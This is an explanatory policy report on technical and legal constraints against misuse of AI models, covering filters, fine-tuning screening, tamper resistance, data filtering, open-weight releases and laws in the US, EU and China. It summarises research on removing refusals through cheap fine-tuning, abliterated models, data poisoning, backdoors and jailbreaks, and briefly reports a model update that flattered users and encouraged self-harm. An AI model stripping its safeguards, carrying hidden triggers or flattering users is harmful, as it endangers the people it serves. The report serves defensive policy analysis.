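Developers can limit misuse by giving customers the results of a model's work instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can have the model scan their own code for weaknesses and suggest repairs. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use its models on clients' behalf if the clients receive only finished work and never give the model instructions. These arrangements restrict honest experts as well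 as misusers.

A law that imposed common constraints would have to address these exemptions. If each developer could decide which customers to exempt, those refused by one could go to another with laxer vetting, and the constraints would restrict only customers who hadn't applied for an exemption.

### Screening a fine-tuning service

Marlow could instead try to train the refusals away through the developer's fine-tuning service. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening customers and running filters over their training examples. The developer can remove bad examples, send doubtful ones to a person for review, or reject the whole set. It can also give the model the same tests before and after training. If the original refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a break-in and Marlow's copy refuses only 60, the developer can decline to run the copy.

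Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo a model's safety training. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which this took surprisingly few examples, sometimes only dozens. If Marlow hid 50 harmful examples among 50,000 ordinary customer-service conversations, they would make up 0.1% of the data.

Harmless-looking data is harder to deal with. A filter checks individual examples for forbidden content, but the risk comes from how the whole dataset changes the weights. Training on data with no forbidden content can still weaken the model's refusals. A stricter filter wouldn't help much, since the examples contain nothing obviously wrong, and it would reject more data from honest customers.

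Testing the finished copy avoids this problem because it measures what the model does, though only on the questions in the test. A model can also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular cue, so a test without the cue will miss it. In October 2025, UK AI Security Institute researchers working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than people had believed.

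The filters around a hosted model remain in place after fine-tuning, so they might still block the reply if Marlow's copy answers a request it would once have refused. Probes are more fragile because they read the model's internal calculations, which fine-tuning alters. Developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of a model. A separate filter that reads only the conversation doesn't have this problem.

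### A safety module that developers share

Developers that need similar filters could share one. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that specialist firms, under strict government oversight, could sell modules that estimate how likely an AI system's planned action is to violate someone's rights, and how serious the violation would be. The module would block the plan if the risk exceeded a set level, and otherwise count the risk against the plan.

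A shared filter is attractive because developers could pool their money. If ten developers each have $5 million to spend on a filter, they could put $50 million into building and testing one, instead of building ten and testing each moderately well. Smaller developers would gain most, which partly answers the complaint that strict rules favour large companies. Developers can already adopt some filters built by others, including Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard.

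Bajgar and Horenovsky expect developers to share modules within groups of similar systems rather than use one module for every system. A household robot and a program that trades shares take very different actions, so one module can check both only if someone translates their plans into a common format. They expect the number of groups to depend on how much work this translation takes. Chatbots are an easier case because their requests and replies are already text.

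A flaw in a shared filter would affect every system that uses it, but separate filters aren't clearly safer when a misuser needs only one of them to fail. Suppose any given filter has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can find. If ten equally capable models share one filter, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting through to all ten. If each model has its own filter and the filters fail independently, the attacker has about a 40% chance of getting through at least one. A shared flaw is worse for harms that grow with the number of systems affected, such as accidents with agents that thousands of companies use. Attackers also have more to gain from finding a shared flaw, though a single repair would fix every system.

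Different filters are most useful when they guard the same model, because an attacker then has to beat all of them. If an attack has a 5% chance of beating each of two independent filters, it has a 0.25% chance of beating both. Real filters aren't independent, however. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate filters of different sizes, all of which Anthropic had trained on similar data. The two separate filters tended to misjudge the same exchanges. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs, and combining it with one of them blocked more attacks than combining the two filters did.

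Evidence on whether weaknesses carry over between developers is less direct. The hundredfold spread FAR.AI found shows that some companies' safeguards are much stronger than others', but the same trick could still work on several of them. The institute's automated technique works against more than one well-defended system, which suggests that their filters have a similar kind of weakness, even if each needs its own jailbreak. If so, separate filters fail together more often than assumed in the calculation, and developers would lose less diversity by sharing filters.

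A sensible rule might therefore require a shared filter and at least one safeguard of a different kind. Probes would suit this second requirement, since each developer has to train them on its own model anyway.

Bajgar and Horenovsky also warn against relying on a module that only blocks a system's plans. If developers train the system only to succeed at its task, it may learn to find harmful plans that the module fails to recognise. They would prefer to include the penalty in the system's training, though this makes the module harder to add to a finished product.

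### The developer's own access

None of these layers binds the developer, which writes the filters, decides which requests go through them and can run the model without them. Developers already make less restricted versions for some purposes. According to PYMNTS, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and the Frontier Model Forum describes giving safety researchers versions with less refusal training. There are good reasons for this, but it means removing a safeguard from a hosted model can be a routine decision inside one company.

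A legal duty to use filters would have to cover the developer's internal use of the model as well as the service it sells. Someone outside the company would also need to inspect internal use, because a regulator that tested only the public service could find every filter working while the developer's staff used the model without filters.

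## Constraints on models that the operator holds

When Marlow downloads an open-weight model, it chooses what software runs alongside the weights, so it can leave out the filters and probes that guard a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish filters for their open-weight models anyway, and an honest operator that runs a help desk has good reason to install one. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that these filters prevent accidental misuse and deter unskilled people from deliberate misuse. (Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI is the Chinese developer of the GLM models.) But Marlow's managers want the break-in and can hire someone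 with the skill to run the model without a filter.

The developer can't monitor or repair Marlow's copy either. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

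### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A model's refusals come with its weights, but a little fine-tuning can undo them, on a hosted model or a downloaded one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The attack also worked on the open-weight model Llama 2.

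The likely reason is that safety training changes very little of the model, so a little more training undoes it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves those abilities intact.

Marlow might not have to do any training. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse in the journal CTC Sentinel, Hadley (2026) reports a pilot test in which "abliterated" models, modified to remove refusals, had almost no guardrails left. One skilled team can modify a model once and publish it for everyone else, so most operators only need to find the right file and have the hardware to run it.

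At this level of access, a constraint still binds Marlow only if it is in the weights and hard to train away.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a dangerous subject, an operator has no hidden knowledge to uncover and would have to teach the subject from the beginning. That takes suitable training data, which may be harder to get than computing time.

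O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). They wanted the models to lack knowledge of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they tested for this knowledge indirectly, with questions on related but harmless topics such as laboratory methods in virology.

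The filter used a list of keywords drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

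The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess from the form of the answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the test. The team found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

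The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific writing. A step is one round of adjusting the weights on a small batch of text. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner. The researchers stopped the attack after 10,000 steps, so the filtered models might have withstood more.

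Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They think the data could be the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous data should be even harder to assemble, but they did not measure how much an attacker would need.

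The method has a large gap, because an operator with the right documents can supply what the training left out. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find those documents could also read them without a model. That is fair for a trained biologist, but a novice may need the model to make sense of the documents.

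Filtering also seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because helping someone alter a virus requires precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas being abusive requires hardly any.

Marlow's break-in is a difficult case for this defence. Programmers and security teams need much of the same knowledge as an intruder, and Casper and colleagues list hacking among the subjects where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work. A developer that filtered out all of this knowledge would probably end up with a model that is worse at programming.

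### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can also try to make the finished weights hard to retrain. In one family of methods, the developer simulates an attack during training by fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour for a few steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would make less progress. The developer repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its ordinary skills. If the method works, a short course of harmful training has little effect on the model.

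The developer simulates only some attacks, and an attacker can use a different one or continue for longer. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of these defences often claim they resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences hold for only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure of several hundred steps for the best methods of making a model forget.

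This gap between inventors' and outsiders' results is also a reason for caution about data filtering, because the 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filter. However, that team ran longer attacks than any earlier study it compared itself with. Common tests would help settle such questions, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for comparing models under fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering.

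Defences of this kind also weaken as AI improves. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that fine-tuning a model currently takes some engineering skill, but that companies are trying to build agents that can do AI research. An operator with a good enough agent could have it do the engineering, which would leave money as the main barrier.

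### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning methods try to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. Developers could apply them to an existing model instead of paying to train another. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, changes the model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity, while harmless material produces the same activity as before.

O'Brien and colleagues compared this method with their filter.

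| What the attacker does | Model trained on filtered data | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further on the dangerous subject | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
| Trains it further on harmless encyclopedia text | Stays ignorant | Soon recovers the knowledge |
| Puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Struggles to answer |
| Combines further training with such a passage | Answers well | Answers well |

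The result for encyclopedia text is especially bad for circuit breaking, because if training on unrelated text brings the knowledge back, the method had hidden it without removing it. Concordia AI and Z.AI reach the same conclusion about unlearning in general, and cite work in which ten unrelated examples were enough to defeat leading methods.

Circuit breaking makes a model worse at using dangerous information in a prompt, which filtering does not do. A model with both defences withstood more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But attacks that combined further training with a helpful passage in the prompt defeated every version, including the model with both defences.

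O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data to try to make the correct facts harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe newer work that confines selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer can leave those modules out of the published model. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

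### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers test an open-weight model only in the form they release, which reveals little about what it could do after an operator modifies it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers acted as an attacker who had expert staff, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but could not build such a model from scratch.

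OpenAI's researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking puzzles of the kind found in student competitions.

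The main baseline was o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. In cybersecurity, it never scored higher than o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

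The team also compared gpt-oss's biology capabilities with those of three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss generally performed best, often by a small margin. Without the extra training, at least one of the other models usually matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available to misusers but would not significantly advance them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and judged that even the altered model did not reach High in either field.

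The comparison with rival models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the rival models the same harmful training. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI was also testing its own product, though it published the method and brought in outsiders for part of the work.

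OpenAI's gpt-oss was acceptable to release because of its limited ability. Its refusals failed almost completely, and the data filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can learn a subject from half the available documents if there are enough of them. O'Brien and colleagues' filter may have worked better because they deleted every flagged document from the main stage of training.

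These results are over a year old. Refusals are probably still easy to remove from the models of late 2026, because developers teach them in much the same way. But the reassuring conclusion about capability does not carry over to these models. OpenAI was already treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by a year or less, comparable models should be available to download by now. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of dual-use risks, so at least one open-weight developer thinks its own models have become more dangerous.

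It is harder to say whether the filtering result carries over. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model might learn a subject from fewer documents, or use the harmless material that remains to work out what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues treat both as open questions.

### Whether tamper resistance is good enough to require

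Specialists' assessments from 2026 are fairly consistent. Casper and colleagues, who include the two lead researchers on the filtering experiment, say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most make this burdensome, and are not sure they can make it burdensome enough to be useful. Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well these methods work in the real world. Concordia AI and Z.AI rank data filtering among the most durable defences available, but would not rely on it alone.

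A law requiring safeguards that no operator could remove would therefore demand something no developer knows how to build. Requiring safeguards to withstand a minimum number of training steps would be a poor substitute, because running thousands of steps costs so little. It would be more realistic to require developers to filter specified subjects out of the training data and to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's before release, since both are feasible now. Checking compliance would be laborious because an inspector would have to examine the data itself. Cryptographic methods can prove what data went into a model, but Casper and colleagues say they take too much computing to use on large models.

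Very few developers report doing any of this. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight leading developers. Seven had published the weights of at least one model, and the institute listed no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of them. The eighth, Anthropic, had released no weights. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The table combines the two surveys for the seven developers.

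| Developer | Open-weight models | Tamper-resistant safeguards | Safety filtering or selection of data | Test of a maliciously altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | None listed | A paragraph | Separate paper |
| Google | Gemma 3 | None listed | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | None listed | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek | R1 | None listed | No mention | No mention |
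| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 and 4.6 | None listed | No mention | No mention |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | None listed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| xAI | Grok 1 | None listed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. IBM gave the fullest account of its data, in a dedicated section, while Nvidia and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph. None of the ten reports mentioned training a model to resist tampering, but Bengio and colleagues say that OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in gpt-oss. The most likely explanation is that they, unlike the Future of Life Institute, count data filtering as a tamper-resistance technique.

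The table describes models from 2025, and practice may have improved since. But Casper and colleagues point out that companies have little commercial reason to pay for such safeguards. The competitive problem is the same as for hosted models, but here there are far fewer proven safeguards that a law could require.

### The dispute over publishing weights

If safeguards in the weights are unreliable, the remaining option is to keep the weights of some models private. Serious proposals for this would not ban all open-source AI. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that how openly a developer may release an advanced model should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Concordia AI and Z.AI apply their framework only to models near the leading edge in a dangerous field.

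The case for restriction is that developers cannot recall a published model, and others can remove its protections. Harm has already occurred on a large scale in one area. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they argue that developers may discover that a model is dangerous only after releasing it.

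Supporters of open weights argue first that publishing weights helps research. Some work on how models function internally is impossible without the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly with them. Opponents usually reply that developers can give vetted researchers access without publishing the weights. That would preserve much of the research, but developers would be choosing their own critics, and researchers at poorer institutions would probably get access last.

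The second argument for open-weight models is that they help defenders. A hospital or security team can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company, adapt it to its own systems, and keep using it if a supplier cuts off access. But attackers get the same model on the same day, so openness only helps overall if defenders put it to use faster. Large software firms might manage that, but a small hospital probably would not.

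Independence from a few suppliers is the strongest argument for openness, because restricted access cannot easily provide it. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would have to rent one from a foreign company and accept its terms. Supporters of restriction can reply that older and weaker models would remain open. Those models would be adequate for a ministry that wants to translate documents, but not for a government that wants its own cyber defences to match its neighbours'.

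Gomes also argues that restrictions move misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. He cites a smuggling ring that exported at least $160 million worth of restricted chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade controls, but the first also shows that controls make smuggling harder and more expensive. Neither shows how many would-be misusers would find an equally good model elsewhere. Gomes prefers to put controls in the chips themselves.

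He adds that fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards of hosted models, so restricting access to weights doesn't fix the underlying weakness. That is true of refusals, but a developer that hosts the fine-tuned copy can still filter its replies and shut it down, and it can do neither when the copy runs on Marlow's machines.

Another defence of openness is that a release does little harm if equally capable models are already available. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison for gpt-oss. The reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already published, the tenth will be about 63% more dangerous than the original baseline model, although no single release looked significant. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

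Some supporters of openness favour limits for their own reasons. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece, warns that one major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. A staged release is the usual compromise. Z.AI first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The early stages give defenders time to repair their software and the developer a chance to change its mind before anyone, including Marlow, can download the model.

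## What laws now require

Laws on advanced AI differ mainly in how much they leave the developer to decide. The lightest laws only require the developer to publish a plan for managing serious risks. Others require it to follow that plan, or to reduce particular risks to an acceptable level by whatever means it chooses. A law creates a shared constraint in the full sense only if it names something an AI system must not do and requires every developer it covers to build in safeguards against that behavior.

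| Duty | What the developer still decides | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | What the plan contains | California, New York, Illinois |
| Follow the published plan | What to promise, and when to change it | California, New York, Illinois |
| Reduce a named risk to an acceptable level | What is acceptable, and which safeguards to use | EU, for the most capable models |
| Build in a specified limit | Which safeguards to use | EU, for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; China, for a list of forbidden content |

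How strict a duty is depends little on how many people a failure could hurt. The American laws and the EU's duties on the most capable models cover weapons and large cyberattacks, yet they leave developers the most freedom. The limits that laws do specify mostly concern sexual images and forbidden speech.

### Safety plans in three American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) explain that each of these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. These commitments are legally binding once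 published.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar, though it requires a more detailed plan and faster reports.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers covered | At least 10²⁶ operations in training; revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Much the same |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it in more detail and follow it |
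| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, describes Illinois's SB 315 and the New York law as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

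Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence, and checks their claims. The law does not specify which requests a model must refuse, or how reliably. Singer and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that AI changes quickly and companies have much of the technical expertise, so a rule written too early could entrench a policy that doesn't work. Their argument is good where nobody knows which safeguards work, as with open-weight models, but weaker for filters against help with biological weapons, which several companies already run at little cost.

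Making a plan binding also gives a developer a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for 30 days and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first breaks the law if it stops after 29 days, while a prosecutor would struggle to show that the second had broken it. SB 53 also lets a developer change its plan if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause.

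The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost a developer $13 million a year more than it saved. Avoiding a single $1 million fine wouldn't make up that difference, although a regulator might find many violations, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

SB 53 partly covers developers' use of their own models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But they only have to report the risk. The law doesn't require them to keep a public service's filters on when their own staff use the model.

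Marlow's theft of a price sheet is far too small to fall under SB 53, which concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Even a much larger attack might fall outside the law's cyberattack category if Marlow's staff supervised the agent closely, because that category covers only attacks an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight.

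### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety duties apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, grants a waiver. The Act calls such models general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU.

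Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test the models, including by attacking them as someone trying to misuse them would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act goes further than SB 53 because it requires mitigation. A developer that wrote a weak plan and followed it could comply with SB 53 but still violate the AI Act.

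The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies some of the detail, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
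- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over the model

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the safeguards that the Code suggests, which include filters, refusal training, continuous monitoring and access in stages. Most are things that developers of hosted models already do. The developer chooses among them according to the risks it finds.

Each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of risk, apply a safety margin, and release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose one developer's higher tier begins when a model succeeds in 10% of simulated attacks on company networks, and its new model succeeds in 8%. With a safety margin of three percentage points, the developer must treat the model as having reached that tier and add stronger filters.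 A rival whose tier begins at 30% could release an identical model without those filters, and both companies would have followed the Code's procedure. The AI Office receives both companies' full frameworks and could object to the looser one, so how similar the limits are depends heavily on the Office.

The safety margin has to allow for people getting around the safeguards, which is particularly difficult for open-weight models. Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily that the developer can hardly count them as mitigation. Taken seriously, the Code would let the developer publish the weights only if the model would be acceptable without refusals. OpenAI ran a similar worst-case test on gpt-oss.

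Outside evaluators should also test each new leading model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. That version shows them roughly what an operator would have after removing the refusals.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say the Code handles misuse reasonably well when it consists of one harmful request. They are less confident about how it handles agents, which can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. They also point out that outside evaluations happen at set times and may miss misuse that develops slowly. This criticism is fair, but it applies less to hosted models whose developers monitor accounts over weeks.

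The preamble to the EU's amending regulation of July 2026 states that codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities need not presume a signatory is obeying the Act. A developer may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate when arguing that it complies. Gardhouse and colleagues, by contrast, write that following the Code does create a presumption of conformity.

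### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on these models began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, more than most safeguards would cost.

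The European Union has also adopted detailed rules on how these powers work. They require the Commission to specify how a developer must technically provide access to a model, and they cover how it uses independent experts and how it opens and closes cases that could lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for enforcing constraints on how developers use their models internally, which outsiders rarely see.

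By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer under these powers. That isn't surprising after four months, and it is little evidence of how strict the Commission will be. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The closest thing to a test case falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission used it to open a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. The law lets the Commission act against X, but it doesn't cover an image generator that someone downloads and runs at home.

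### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU has since banned some AI systems that produce such material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden AI practices. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in sexual activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. It also covers child sexual abuse material, including entirely synthetic material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

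The ban applies to providers, which in the AI Act means, roughly, whoever puts a system on the market under its own name. A provider can break it in two ways. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The other is to offer a system that meets both of these conditions:

- Producing the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, "without requiring significant technical modification".
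- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

For a general image generator, whether the ban applies depends on the safeguards the provider has built in. If two companies offered the same model and only one had adequate filters, the other would break the law. The ban is fully a shared constraint because it specifies what the system must not do, no provider can opt out, and it has no threshold for computing power, unlike the EU's duties on systemic risk.

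According to the preamble, providers may still develop models that are technically able to make such images. It lists safeguards that could satisfy the law, including cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation gives no figure for "sufficiently", so providers, regulators and eventually courts will have to work out what failure rate the law allows.

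Tying the rule to the state of the art has a useful effect on competition. Under the ban, a company can't justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival, and a company that invents a better affordable filter may raise the standard for everyone. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

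Before the EU adopted the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that the rule should cover a system only if its provider lacked adequate safeguards and also took no corrective action after misuse. The final text adopts the idea of judging a system by its safeguards but seems stricter. On its most natural reading, a provider needs measures both to prevent misuse and to correct it.

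AlgorithmWatch also worried about the effect on open-source AI, where the regulation is hardest to apply. Deleting a few lines of code, which was enough to disable Stable Diffusion's early filter, is probably not a "significant technical modification", so such a filter would not protect the provider. Fine-tuning an image model to produce the forbidden material might count as significant, even though it can be cheap and someone else may already have published the result. The regulation does not define the phrase. Many open-weight releases will pass if regulators judge a modification by the skill it requires, but few will if they judge it by how easily an ordinary person can get an altered copy.

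Because the ban covers AI systems, a developer might also argue that it has published only a model. The preamble weakens this argument by mentioning open-source releases among the circumstances that affect which corrective measures are reasonable, but it does not settle the point. A developer that publishes only weights has a stronger argument than one that runs a website.

The subject suits this kind of rule because the forbidden act is fairly easy to define and has almost no legitimate use without consent. Even so, the EU needed several exceptions. Cartoons are exempt, as are edits that don't increase nudity or change the sexual activity shown. Police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards can also be lawful where national law allows them.

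The treatment of consent could be a model for rules on computer intrusion. Under the preamble, a provider that intends its system to make intimate images lawfully should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A comparable rule for break-in tests would require the provider to collect proof that Tessel had agreed to the test. Marlow's cover story would then fail unless the managers could also forge the proof.

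The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for the duties on systemic risk. The AI Office enforces the ban when the same company supplies both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and when the system is built into one of the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most other cases, so a small undressing app built on someone else's model would usually fall to them. The Commission says that effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

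### China's refusal tests

China requires a minimum refusal rate, which the European texts do not. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a set of tests for generative AI services in February 2024. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, builds on that document and took effect in November 2025. The standard is officially a recommendation, but in practice companies must register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, and the authorities use the standard to judge whether a service is safe enough.

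The provider assembles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. In a separate test on at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

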